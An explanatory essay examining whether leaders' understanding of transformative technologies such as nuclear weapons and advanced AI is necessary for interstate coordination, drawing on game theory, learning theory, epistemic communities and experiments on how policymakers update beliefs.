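# Do leaders have to understand a transformative technology before states can coordinate on it?

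## The claim and the basic ideas behind it

A transformative technology is one that could change the balance of power between states or endanger all of them. Nuclear weapons are the standard example, and many researchers put advanced artificial intelligence (AI) in the same class. One state's decision to build such a technology affects every other state, so governments have reason to coordinate, or adjust their conduct to one another by agreement. The agreement may be as modest as a telephone hotline or as demanding as a binding treaty. Scholars and policy analysts disagree about what has to happen before states can coordinate.

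One common view is that leaders have to understand a transformative technology before states can coordinate on it. The leaders who matter are the decision makers who can commit a state or block its commitment, such as heads of government, ministers and senior officials. On this view, they need strategic understanding, which means grasping what the technology can do, what it puts at stake, and how their own choice and a rival's together decide the outcome. Eric Drexler, in the essay *Rethinking Our Options*, writes that technical developments could combine to create options that could become real "if widely understood". *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, takes as its precedent the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose task was to build scientific consensus and agreement among the world's decision makers.

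Chatham House (2026), the London foreign-policy institute, instead blames the deadlock over AI on a "fundamental misalignment among the main players". It argues that countries chasing growth do not want regulation to slow them down, and that geopolitical rivals cannot trust each other to observe limits on military capabilities. If that is right, better-informed leaders could still fail to agree because their interests would still conflict.

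### The strong form and the weak form

The strong form of the claim is that states coordinate on a transformative technology only if their decision makers understand it. The weak form is just that understanding makes coordination more likely. People easily confuse the two, although quite different evidence would refute each.

The strong form of the claim, that leaders' understanding is necessary, is false if there is even one clear case of states reaching an agreement on a technology their decision makers did not understand. Cases in which leaders understand a danger thoroughly and still sign nothing show only that understanding is not sufficient for agreement.

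That different claim is easy to doubt even in theory. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) imagine an American government on the verge of building artificial superintelligence, an AI system that vastly exceeds human performance across nearly all cognitive tasks. The government sees a 10% chance that building it will end in a loss of control that threatens human survival. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not, which it considers equally bad. A government that cares above all about its own survival goes ahead, without having misunderstood anything. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint on whether states might halt work on superintelligence, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) examine an argument in which self-interest is likewise not enough. On that argument, a halt is feasible only if it serves each state's interest, but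 it could do so and still fail, for instance because nobody can check compliance.

The weak form is about how often states agree, so one case cannot settle it. It would be false if, across comparable cases, states with well-informed leaders agreed no more often than states with ignorant ones. Comparable cases are scarce, so the weak form is equally hard to establish or refute.

The strong form becomes impossible to refute if any agreement between states counts as proof that their leaders understood enough to reach it. A fair test needs separate evidence of what leaders understood, such as minutes, briefing papers or private letters. It also needs a standard, set in advance, for how much understanding is enough, because a minister may know that a weapon can destroy a city but have no idea how a rival will respond to it. Timing matters too, because leaders may learn about a technology while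 negotiating over it, in which case their understanding is partly a result of coordination.

### From information to an agreement

Between a fact about a technology and a working agreement lie four steps:

1. Information about the technology reaches decision makers.
2. They understand it, including what it implies for their rivals' choices.
3. They come to prefer restraint, at least if their rivals hold back too.
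4. The states reach an agreement, and it holds.

The chain can break at any of these points, and the remedy depends on which one. Briefings and scientific panels help if the facts are not getting through, but they do little for a government that understands the facts and wants to race.

Advocates most often take for granted that leaders who understand a technology will want to coordinate on it. The political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, pointed out that people who agree about the situation can still differ over how much they would give up for a little more security. Decision makers also act on how vulnerable they feel, which may differ from how vulnerable they are. Roussel and colleagues make the same point in their argument about AI, in which states respond to how bad their leaders think a disaster would be. Information can therefore change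 policy by changing perceptions, but it can move leaders either toward coordination or away from it. A leader who learns how powerful a technology is learns both why it is dangerous and why a rival's monopoly on it would be intolerable.

The last step poses a separate difficulty because, as Jervis observed, decision makers cannot bind their successors. New leaders come to power, values shift, and an agreement that rested on one leader's understanding may not last after that leader leaves office.

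The strong form of the claim requires this chain to be the only way to reach an agreement. But states might also agree for reasons that don't require much knowledge of the technology. They might give up little by holding back, their voters might demand an agreement, or the terms might hurt a rival more than them.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust game

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. W. W. Norton's *A Primer on Game Theory* defines an equilibrium as an outcome in which each side is making its best response to the other, so neither can gain by changing course alone. Most of the argument about whether understanding leads to restraint relies on two small games.

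In the prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both do better if both hold back than if both race. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses the payoffs in the table to set out a view of AI competition that it then argues against. Each cell gives State A's payoff first and State B's second. Only the ranking of each state's payoffs matters.

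| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If State B holds back, State A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for A in both columns, and B can reason the same way. Two leaders who understand the table perfectly will therefore both race and end up in the bottom right-hand cell with 2 each, when they could have had 3. But if both wrongly believe that racing alone would bring them less than joint restraint, and they trust each other, they will hold back and get 3 each. In a true prisoner's dilemma, then, a shared mistake can produce restraint that a correct understanding would prevent, which counts against the weak form of the claim as well as the strong one.

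In the trust game, also called the stag hunt or the assurance game, each side prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. The name "stag hunt" comes from Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, though any of them can desert to chase a rabbit. Jervis ranks the outcomes for each hunter from best to worst: all hunt the stag; he chases a rabbit while the others stay; all chase rabbits; he stays while someone else deserts. Compared with the first table, only the 3 and the 4 trade places.

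| Trust game | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

This game has two equilibria, one in which both sides hold back and one in which both race, and which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do. Suppose A thinks B will hold back with probability *p*. If the payoffs stand for real magnitudes, A expects 4*p* from holding back and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) from racing, so holding back is better only when *p* is above two thirds. A leader who understands the danger and sincerely wants restraint will still race if he thinks there is a 60% chance that his rival will hold back.

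The threshold depends on the payoffs. If the value of joint restraint rises from 4 to 10, the threshold falls to about 22%. This illustrates Katzke and Futerman's argument that the worse a race is compared with joint restraint, the less confidence a state needs in the other side. The threshold rises when abstaining alone becomes worse. If the payoff for doing so drops from 0 to −10 and joint restraint is still worth 4, A must be more than 92% sure that B will hold back. Jervis gives the example of a hunter who will starve if he eats nothing today. He is likely to go after the rabbit even if he prefers venison and trusts his companions.

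Scholars disagree about which game describes a given technology. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal study of AI regulation, treats AI development as a prisoner's dilemma, which it describes as a basic barrier to cooperation where no third party can enforce a bargain. Katzke and Futerman argue that among "informed and rational" states a race to superintelligence is a trust game, because racing risks war, loss of control and the collapse of the winner's own political order. Their conclusion depends on how large those risks are relative to the prize, and readers who value the prize more highly will still see a prisoner's dilemma. *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation*, a 1983 article in the *American Political Science Review*, argues that both games are usually inadequate models of the problem. One simplification is that each table allows each state only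 one move. Jervis notes that when rivals expect to play the prisoner's dilemma indefinitely, racing is no longer the only rational response, and the situation resembles the stag hunt.

Governments began ranking outcomes in this way without help from game theorists. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 on railway building near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Its author compared three possibilities: only Britain builds, only Russia builds, or both build. He concluded that Britain should build. Although he had plenty of information, he never mentioned the fourth possibility, that neither would build, and Jervis remarks that this omission strongly biased the analysis.

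### Common knowledge and verification

A fact is common knowledge when each side knows it, knows that the other knows it, knows that the other knows that they know it, and so on without end. Everyone can know a fact without it being common knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* gives the example of students who each come to class knowing that the instructor will be late, but who may have no idea that the others know it too. The difference matters in the trust game because each player's best move depends on what he expects the other to do. Two presidents may each have concluded privately that a technology is too dangerous to race for, and each may race anyway because he believes the other has not grasped the danger. The first reason Jervis lists for a hunter to expect desertion is that the other man "might not understand the situation". A hunter who voices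 this suspicion makes desertion even more likely, because the others then have reason to fear that he will desert. Strict common knowledge requires an endless series of beliefs that no real official holds, and the current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes less demanding variants, such as approximate common knowledge and common belief. For practical purposes, each side needs enough confidence that the other understands the situation, and that the other is confident of the first side's understanding.

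Verification is the means by which one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish it from enforcement, which changes the payoffs by penalizing a breach, whereas verification only supplies information. Katzke and Futerman explain that information can be enough in the trust game. Each side would still race if the other did, but neither can race unseen, so neither has a reason to start. Verification is not enough in a prisoner's dilemma played only once, because each side does better by racing even when its rival is plainly holding back. The parties then need either enforcement or a long future together, in which a side that cheats today loses the other's restraint later. A long future helps only if each side can tell restraint from cheating, an ability that Oye (1985) treats as central in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*. Fudenberg and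 Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, show in a model of two competing firms that restraint is harder to sustain when each can hide its progress for a time. Katzke and Futerman also cite work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because monitoring must reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing so much that it endangers the inspected state. This problem alone can make leaders on both sides give up on an agreement, even when they understand the weapon and want to limit it.

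### Shallow and deep coordination

Coordination is shallow when it leaves each state free to do what it was going to do anyway, as regular talks, a hotline or an exchange of scientific findings do. Deep coordination requires a state to accept limits it would not otherwise choose, such as giving up a weapon it wanted, slowing a programme in which it was ahead, or letting foreign inspectors into its laboratories. The further an agreement's requirements are from what the state would have done without it, the deeper the coordination. An unwritten understanding that stops a prized project is therefore deeper than a formal treaty against a weapon that nobody wants. The proposals that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum collect for AI cover most of this range, from joint work on safety techniques, through mandatory testing and monitoring, to a collective decision not to build the most capable systems.

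Claims about modest coordination and claims about limits that require sacrifice need different evidence. A leader can see the use of a hotline by understanding only that crises happen and that misreadings during them are dangerous. Rivals in a prisoner's dilemma can set one up and keep racing. If leaders who know little about a technology agree on a hotline, they refute the claim that states cannot coordinate at all without understanding it, but not the narrower claim that states must understand it before they will accept limits that require sacrifice. The narrower claim matters most to people who want to restrain a dangerous technology. Chatham House accepts that limited coordination on AI is possible in narrow domains but sees no way to resolve the conflict of interests at the frontier.

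Talks are also weak evidence because states negotiate to gain an advantage as well as to cooperate. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) warns against the inference, common among scholars, that arms control negotiations show rivals becoming more cooperative. A state may, for example, seek terms that bind its adversary more tightly than itself. Such a treaty can require major changes from one party and almost none from the other. The party that changes little may have signed because it understood the rivalry very well, whatever it thought of the danger the treaty was supposed to address.

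## What it means for a leader to understand a technology strategically

A government can employ many people who know a technology well while the person who has to decide about it cannot foresee what the decision will lead to. Any test of whether coordination requires understanding therefore has to specify what the decision maker must know. A weapon that destroys satellites is a convenient example, because the basic facts about it are simple. A leader can understand it at four levels:

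1. Effects: he knows that a missile can shatter a satellite and that the fragments may stay in orbit for years.
2. Stakes: he knows that his own armed forces use satellites to communicate and to detect missile launches, and that the fragments can hit any country's satellites, including his.
3. Interaction: he sees that if he deploys the weapon his rival probably will too, and that in a crisis each side will then be tempted to shoot before it goes blind. He can compare this outcome with the others, in which neither side deploys or only one does.
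4. The rival's view: he has grounds for judging whether the rival's leaders see all this, and whether they believe that he does.

A leader who understands a technology strategically knows its effects, what is at stake, and how states' choices about it affect each other. This understanding does not include knowing the rival's view, though in a trust game that knowledge can decide the outcome.

Leaders do not have to reach these levels in order. An engineer who designs a missile may know its effects better than anyone without having thought about how a rival would respond. The British army's railway memorandum of 1903 fell short at the level of interaction, since it left out the outcome in which neither side built. The rival's view is especially easy to get wrong, because a leader can mistake his assumptions about it for knowledge. In *Introduction* (1992), the opening essay of a journal issue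 on experts and international policy, the political scientist Peter Haas notes that decision makers tend to presume that the people who receive their signals see the world as they do.

A leader's understanding of a technology is accurate enough if he has the main consequences roughly right and knows how each side would rank them. Requiring him to know the correct odds as well would disqualify nearly everyone. Haas quotes the social theorist Jon Elster, who thought that decision makers could at most list the possible outcomes, "not estimate their probabilities". A leader should also be judged by the evidence of his own day. If he accepted the best science available, he did not misunderstand the technology merely because later research overturned that science.

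### Awareness, alarm and expertise

Being aware of a technology falls short of all four levels of understanding it. A minister who has read out a speech on anti-satellite weapons, for example, may never have heard that destroying a satellite leaves fragments in orbit.

Leaders can be alarmed by a technology however much or little they know about it. A frightened leader who cannot say what his rival would do next might sign a ban or order a crash programme. But fear can also lead to understanding. Haas observes that decision makers do not always recognise how little they understand, and often turn to experts only after a crisis or shock.

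Few leaders have technical expertise, meaning knowledge of how a technology works and how to build it. Haas cites Jean Blondel, who classed only 9.5% of the ministers serving between 1945 and 1981 as specialists. Most of those were civil engineers, electrical engineers and agronomists, so the share with training relevant to a nuclear weapon must have been even smaller. If understanding required expertise, the strong form of the claim would be false, because governments run by non-specialists have signed many weapons treaties.

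Experts can also disagree about strategy. Joseph Nye (1987), in *Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes*, quotes two Soviet officers who in 1965 took opposite positions on nuclear war. General Talenskii concluded that no illusion was more dangerous than the idea that such a war could still serve political ends. Lieutenant Colonel Rybkin warned that rejecting the possibility of victory in advance would lead to "moral disarmament" and fatalism. Both were professional soldiers who presumably knew what the weapons did. An American president who had read both would have struggled to tell which view the Soviet leadership held.

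### Learning and changes of policy

Political scientists who study how leaders come to understand things call the process learning, and Nye divided it into two kinds. In simple learning, a government uses new information to find better means to the goals it already has. In complex learning, it recognises that its goals conflict with one another, or with the means it has been using, and sets new priorities. Chris Argyris and Donald Schön had earlier drawn a similar distinction for organisations, between "single-loop" and "double-loop" learning.

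An episode in Nye's notes is an example of simple learning. The US Air Force decided that it might be safe enough to keep rail-mobile missiles in garrisons after watching the Soviet Union do so with its SS-24. It had found a new way to base a missile without reconsidering what the missile was for. A government would show complex learning if it came to doubt that a larger arsenal made it safer and stopped pursuing superiority to reduce the risk of war. Complex learning is the more obvious route to deep coordination, but simple learning can also lead to a treaty if leaders conclude that an agreement is a cheaper way to get the security they always wanted.

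Nye looked for learning in five areas of the U.S.-Soviet nuclear relationship: the destructive power of the weapons, the problem of controlling them, their spread to other countries, the stability of the arms race, and the structure of the forces meant to deter an attack. He found different degrees of learning in these areas, so there is no yes-or-no answer to whether leaders understood nuclear weapons. He also argued that learning and the rules that rivals develop affect each other.

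In *Learning and foreign policy* (1994), a review of this research, Jack Levy warned against treating a change of policy as proof of learning, although it is the easiest sign to look for. Learning is a change in beliefs brought about by experience, and governments change course for many other reasons. The money may run out, or voters may replace a leader with someone who always thought differently, so the policy changes without anyone changing their mind. Even when a new generation of officials does share new beliefs, Levy insisted, scholars still have to show that those beliefs, "and not other variables", shaped the policy.

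Leaders can also learn without changing policy. Levy cites Sarah Mendelson's argument that Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader in the early 1980s, had already concluded from failure that his country had to leave Afghanistan, but thought withdrawal politically infeasible. If she is right, Soviet actions alone would not have shown that he had learned anything.

A change of belief is also not always an improvement. Levy counts incorrect learning as an important source of policy change. Showing that experience changed a leader's mind therefore doesn't prove that he understood the technology.

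### Whose understanding counts

States cannot literally understand anything. Hudson (2005), in *Foreign Policy Analysis*, argues that they are abstractions and that only human beings can act. "France understood the danger" is shorthand for a claim about particular French people, and it may be true of a few physicists but not of the president. Individuals matter partly because they draw different lessons from the same events. In a study of how conflicts de-escalate, Bar Simon Tov writes that decision makers react differently to prolonged pain because their beliefs, personalities and readings of the situation differ.

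Leaders may also fail to learn what their subordinates know. Levy cites Lloyd Etheredge, who argued that the US government did not learn from the Bay of Pigs, the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba in 1961, partly because subordinates who told the truth put themselves at risk.

The strong form of the claim is that decision makers themselves must understand the technology. If an adviser's understanding were enough, the claim would be almost empty, because any state able to build a transformative technology probably employs someone who sees the danger.

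The rest of the bureaucracy affects whether an agreement lasts. Officials can build what one president learned into routines that outlive his term, and Levy gives this step more weight than some other scholars of learning do.

### How expert beliefs reach governments

Because few leaders are experts, most of what they know about a technology comes from people who are. Haas's theory of epistemic communities describes how this happens. Haas defines an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that bears on policy. Its members share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence, and a policy aim. They need not be natural scientists. The followers of one school of economics can form an epistemic community, but economists in general cannot, because the profession has no common set of values.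 Interest groups lack shared beliefs about cause and effect. Haas adds that members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the debate if evidence undermined their beliefs about cause and effect, whereas an interest group would carry on.

The process begins when officials face a problem they cannot assess and ask specialists to interpret it. The specialists explain what causes what, describe what each policy would probably do, and rule out some options as unworkable. Some of them take posts in ministries and international secretariats, where their views can outlast the crisis that brought them in. They also exchange ideas with colleagues abroad through conferences, journals and joint research, so several governments may receive similar advice. A government that accepts the advice can then influence others. Emanuel Adler's study of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in the same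 journal issue, applies the theory to arms control.

In Haas's account, experts can shape what a state wants in two ways. They can point out the important features of a problem and let decision makers work out their interests from those, which requires the decision makers to understand something about the problem. They can also tell decision makers what the state's interests are, in which case the decision makers only have to believe them. If states agreed because their leaders took the experts' word, the strong form would be false, even though expert knowledge had produced the agreement.

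Leaders may also use experts without learning from them. Haas describes officials who seek advice to justify a policy they already want, and who can spread the blame if it goes wrong. He thinks experts called in for these reasons sometimes impose their own views anyway. Levy thinks writers on epistemic communities often underemphasise how much freedom a leader gains when experts disagree, since the leader can rely on those who share his ideas. Cross (2013), in *Rethinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, defends the concept of epistemic communities and thinks they are becoming more important, but she finds the literature somewhat unclear about which groups qualify and too narrow in the cases it explores.

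Expert agreement does not guarantee truth. Haas says his theory is about experts' political influence and leaves open whether their advice is correct. Experts may also advise against cooperation. Governments use international commodity agreements to manage trade in raw materials. Efforts to coordinate on these agreements collapsed when new research led to a consensus that cooperation would bring no joint gains. In that case, what experts took to be better knowledge made agreement between governments less likely.

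### Three imaginary leaders

A president could understand anti-satellite weapons at all four levels and still reject a proposed ban and deploy them, if she expected a war within two years and had good evidence that her enemy depended on satellites far more than her own country did. It is better to say that she understood and preferred to race than to say, as a defender of the claim might, that she cannot really have understood. Denying that she understood makes a preference for restraint part of the meaning of "understanding", so that leaders who understand want to hold back by definition. Her case counts only against the idea that understanding is sufficient for coordination.

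Suppose a prime minister knows nothing about orbits and has never considered what his rival might do. He signs the ban because a science adviser he has trusted for twenty years tells him to. If his counterpart signs for the same reason and the ban holds, the two states have coordinated although neither leader understood the weapon. Someone who thinks leaders must understand the technology can reply that the advisers understood it for them. But that changes the claim from one about leaders to one about their staff. It also changes the practical lesson, because a country would then need good advisers whom its leader trusts, and the leader wouldn't need to be briefed on the technology.

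Most real leaders would fall between this prime minister and a leader who works everything out alone. They take an adviser's word that the fragments stay in orbit, then decide for themselves what to do about it. They can still understand the weapon, since almost everyone's knowledge of physics is second-hand. A workable way to tell understanding from mere deference is to ask the leader a question nobody has prepared him for. Suppose the rival offers to stop testing the weapon but wants to keep the missiles it has already built. A leader who understands can explain what he would gain and lose by accepting, without having to go back to his adviser.

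Finally, imagine a dictator who signs the ban because he believes that the fragments of a single satellite would rain down on his capital and kill thousands of people. If the ban really is best for both countries, he has chosen the right policy because of a false belief, so he has coordinated without understanding. His signature binds his country as firmly as anyone's, but his commitment is fragile, because an adviser who corrects his mistake takes away his reason for complying and could undo the agreement.

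A treaty is poor evidence of what its signatories knew, because a historian who had only the signed text could not tell the dictator from a leader who had understood the weapon. These leaders are invented, so they cannot show that real states have ever agreed in these ways.

### Evidence other than the agreement

Anyone who claims that leaders' understanding produced an agreement needs evidence of that understanding other than the agreement itself. A failure to agree likewise doesn't show that leaders lacked understanding, because a leader who refuses to sign may have understood the technology and wanted it anyway.

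Agreements and restraint can have other causes. Cameron (2020) argues in *What History Can Teach* that the superpowers used Cold War arms control to contain challenges to their dominance as well as to seek strategic stability. Nye quotes the historian John Lewis Gaddis, who suggested that American caution about using nuclear weapons may have owed more to moral and public-relations concerns than to fear of escalation.

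Notes from before an agreement are better evidence of what a leader understood than memoirs, which are written by people who know how things turned out. A briefing paper proves only that the information was available, so the leader's questions about it are more revealing because they show what he made of it. Private remarks are usually better evidence than speeches, which may be meant to persuade. Scholars disagree, for instance, about President Truman's references to the "lessons of Munich", the 1938 agreement that let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia. Jack Snyder read them as a tool of persuasion, while Levy thinks Truman had genuinely learned from the episode.

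Haas proposes a more systematic test of expert influence. Researchers would establish what the experts believed from their early publications, testimony and interviews, and trace their contacts with decision makers. They would identify credible alternatives that the experts' influence ruled out, and look for other explanations of what the decision makers did. They would also compare countries and organisations where the experts were active with those where they were not, and study the periods before and after. The same design would suit a study of leaders' understanding if there were pairs of governments with similar interests where only one had grasped the danger. Experiments on policymakers can create this contrast by informing only some participants, but the participants do not go on to negotiate treaties.

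Missing records don't show that a leader failed to understand a weapon, because the leader may have discussed it only with people who wrote nothing down. To refute the strong form, a historian needs positive evidence of ignorance, such as a question in the minutes that reveals a basic mistake about the weapon, or an adviser's diary entry complaining that the leader would not read the papers. An agreement with no such evidence on either side counts neither for nor against the claim.

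## Whether informing decision makers changes their views

In science communication, the "deficit model" is the idea that people disagree with experts because they lack facts, and that giving them the facts will change their minds. An adviser who briefs a president on a dangerous technology, hoping he will want to restrain it, is relying on this idea. Researchers can test it by giving officials information and then measuring what they believe and do.

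The best-known evidence against the deficit model comes from the general public. *The Polarizing Impact of Science Literacy and Numeracy on Perceived Climate Change Risks* (Kahan et al., 2012) surveyed about 1,500 American adults, tested their scientific knowledge and numeracy, and asked how serious a risk climate change posed. People with high scores worried slightly less than people with low scores, although the deficit model predicts that they would worry more. They were also more divided. Concern fell as scores rose among people who favoured hierarchy and individualism, but not among people who favoured equality and community. Kahan and colleagues' explanation is that one citizen's opinion has no effect on the climate but can lose him the respect of his friends, so people who reason well may use that skill to defend their group's position.

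This survey polled the public, not leaders, and nobody in it received a briefing. Ministers also face different pressures from citizens. A minister's opinion can change policy, which gives him a reason to get it right, but his party and his voters may punish him for changing his mind. Studies of officials are therefore a better guide to how a briefing affects leaders' views.

### How far officials move

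Statisticians have a standard rule, named after Thomas Bayes, for how far new evidence should change an estimate. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, use it in this form:

new estimate = old estimate + *k* × (evidence − old estimate)

Someone who ignores the evidence has a *k* of 0, and someone who adopts it outright has a *k* of 1. Suppose an official expects a programme to raise school enrolment by 3 percentage points and then reads a study that found 5. If his *k* is one half, he now expects 4. Under the rule, *k* is the variance of the old estimate divided by the combined variance of the old estimate and the evidence. It should be small when the official already had good reasons to be sure, and large when the evidence is precise. An official with a small *k* may therefore be stubborn, or he may already have known a lot.

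*COP21 Climate Negotiators' Responses to Climate Model Forecasts* (Bosetti, Weber and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment in which researchers interviewed 217 policymakers at COP21, the 2015 climate conference in Paris. More than half were active negotiators, and eight headed their delegations. The researchers first asked how likely it was, given countries' pledges, that warming by 2100 would fall into each of four ranges, from below 2°C to above 4°C. They then showed each participant the spread of climate model forecasts for one emissions path and asked for the probabilities again, assuming the world followed that path.

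The preprint of the study reports that 19% of the policymakers adopted the forecasts almost exactly, 61% moved towards them and 18% did not move. As a group, the policymakers stayed closer to their original beliefs than to the forecasts. Bosetti and colleagues argue that anyone who was not a climate scientist, and had no private information about the models, should have taken the forecasts as given. A comparison group of 140 European MBA students started with beliefs similar to the policymakers' and ended closer to the forecasts. The active negotiators ended further from the forecasts than the other policymakers did.

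Local politicians in Brazil reacted similarly. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) asked 764 municipal officials, most of them mayors, to guess how much an early-childhood programme would improve children's test scores in their own towns. The officials could then learn the result of a real trial from Jamaica, Colombia or the United States. On average, they moved their guesses about a third of the way towards the result, though about a quarter did not change their guesses at all. They gave more weight to large studies than to small ones, but by less than Bayesian updating implies.

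Many of the Brazilian officials also wanted the information. Hjort and colleagues gave them tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States and let them trade some for a study's results. The officials gave up tickets worth about US$36 on average, based on the researchers' assumptions about the tickets' value. This figure is only a rough guide to how much they valued research, because they were spending tickets they had been given, not their own money or their town's.

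### Why officials hold on to what they believed

Overconfidence is part of the explanation. Vivalt and Coville surveyed 400 people, mostly at workshops and offices of two development lenders, the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were policymakers, such as programme officers and mid-level ministry staff. They were the kind of people who brief ministers, but few of them could have committed a state to anything. These policymakers had higher expectations of development programmes than researchers did and were more certain of their views, although they were less familiar with the programmes. In Paris, too, the policymakers were more confident in their first answers than the students were.

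But confidence did not explain the Paris negotiators' behaviour, because the confident ones ended no further from the forecasts than the others. Bosetti and colleagues suggest that negotiators may have been wary of giving figures that departed from their country's negotiating position. If so, the experiment recorded what they were willing to tell an interviewer, which may differ from what they believed. Some may also have answered an easier question than the one they were asked. The researchers told them to assume a certain path of emissions, but they may have kept considering whether the world would follow it, which an experienced negotiator could have good reasons to doubt. For both reasons, the study is weaker evidence that negotiators resist science than it appears from its headline figures.

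Vivalt and Coville found signs of a bias towards good news. They asked people to estimate the effect of a programme, then showed them invented results that were randomly better or worse than their estimates. People gave more weight to the better results, although the difference was not statistically significant in every version of the analysis. They also paid too little attention to how precise the results were, but the evidence for this was weaker. Policymakers did not differ significantly from researchers in either bias. In a simulation based on these findings, a typical respondent who read six studies expected an effect about 9% larger than a Bayesian would, and was too confident in that estimate.

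Hjort and colleagues looked for a bias towards good news among the Brazilian officials and did not find one. They also found no tendency for officials to accept only results that confirmed their existing views, which one would expect from the survey of the American public. This may be because preschool programmes did not divide the officials along party lines as climate change divides Americans. Neither study tested whether officials underweight bad news about dangerous technologies. If they do, a warning will change a leader's mind less than an equally well-supported promise of military advantage.

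How researchers present evidence also matters. In Paris, some policymakers saw only the average forecast and the range that covered 90% of the models, while others also saw a dot for every model. Those who saw the dots were more likely to give answers close to the forecasts, except in the range above 4°C. The format made no significant difference to the MBA students, so a test on students alone would have missed the effect. Vivalt and Coville found that people took more account of a study's precision when they saw its sample size than when they saw the equivalent confidence interval.

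Better data will not help officials agree much if they disagree about causes. The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates, is a useful case because its members are experts who all see the same economic data. Laarits, Matthies and colleagues (2026), in *Policy by Committee*, analysed the members' forecasts and arguments from more than forty years of meetings. Members interpreted the same figures differently because they held distinct and lasting beliefs about what causes what in the economy. Evidence still had an influence, because the committee leaned towards members whose beliefs better fitted recent data. *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025) also traces the disagreements mainly to members' beliefs about how the economy works. It adds that members who disagreed about policy rarely cast a dissenting vote, so much of the disagreement does not appear in the voting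 record.

Similarly, two leaders can accept the same facts about an anti-satellite missile but disagree about whether deploying it will deter a rival or provoke him. More information about orbits will not settle that disagreement. A central banker with a bad theory can eventually learn that it is wrong, because new economic data arrives every month. But wars between great powers are rare, so a leader can hold a mistaken theory of deterrence for his whole career without finding out.

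### From a changed belief to a changed policy

The best test of whether information changes policy is a second experiment by Hjort and colleagues. They studied Brazilian mayors, who are directly elected and have considerable personal power over local policy. The researchers randomly selected 881 of 1,818 mayors attending a national convention in 2016 and invited them to a 45-minute session on increasing tax revenue. A presenter described letters that remind people to pay their taxes and explained what trials had found about them. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited called the municipalities to ask whether they were using reminders.

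In the control group, 31.7% were. Attending the session raised the figure by an estimated 10.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 5.3 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from just below zero to about 21 points, so the true effect could be small. The estimate applies only to mayors who attended because of the invitation, and 37.9% of those invited came. Averaged over all invited mayors, the effect was about four points.

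The sessions also made beliefs more accurate. When interviewers asked how much reminder letters increase tax payments, answers from municipalities whose mayor had attended were about 20% closer to the figure presented at the sessions. This was true of both mayors and tax officials, which suggests that the mayors had passed on what they learned.

It is less clear whether the mayors acted because they understood the evidence. Hjort and colleagues could not rule out that a recommendation from the same presenter, without the evidence, would have worked equally well. A mayor who adopted the letters on that basis would resemble the imaginary prime minister who signs a ban on his science adviser's word. The researchers chose the policy partly because it was cheap, simple and uncontroversial, and they warn that changed beliefs may not lead as readily to policies that cost more or divide opinion.

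Reminder letters also differ from arms control because a town that sends them collects more tax whatever other towns do, while a president who stops a weapons programme has to consider whether his rival will stop too. The experiment shows that information can change what a politician does when he has no rival to worry about.

Vivalt and Coville also asked 308 people to divide real money among cash transfers, school meals and further research, and promised to carry out one person's choice. The participants again had no rival, and those who saw larger estimated effects for cash transfers gave 7.1 percentage points more of the money to cash transfers.

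### Games that teach how choices interact

None of these experiments tried to teach officials how their choices combine with a rival's. Some educators use role-playing games to teach this. In one game, World Climate, players act as delegates to the UN climate talks, negotiate emissions cuts, and enter their pledges into C-ROADS, a computer model that calculates how much warming would result. The organisation Climate Interactive developed the model with researchers at MIT. Players usually discover that their first offers fall far short, and that no country can make up the difference alone.

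Rooney-Varga and colleagues (2018), in *Combining Role-Play with Interactive Simulation to Motivate Informed Climate Action*, surveyed more than 2,000 players before and after 39 of these sessions in eight countries. Afterwards the players knew more about climate change, felt more urgency and were more inclined to act. Players whose sense of urgency grew more also became more inclined to act, but players who learned more facts did not, which counts against the deficit model. However, the views people report at the end of a game may not last, and playing a delegate is much easier than being one. The MBA students in the Paris study had also trained to play countries in a climate negotiation. They responded more to the forecasts than the real negotiators did, but the two groups differed in so many other ways that the difference can't be attributed to the training.

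The evidence from Intelligence Rising, a game about a race to build advanced AI, is much weaker. Four teams play, two as governments and two as technology companies. Each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions and divides up its research effort without knowing the others' choices, and it may keep some decisions secret. A facilitator then decides what happens. The most advanced AI in the game would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did, and a dice roll usually determines whether it is safe.

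*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes what three facilitators saw in 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. Players agreed to slow down or develop the technology jointly in only a few games, and they often defected from those agreements. No team delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered this choice in almost every game. Ignorance is a poor explanation, because at least 39 of the games included players who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

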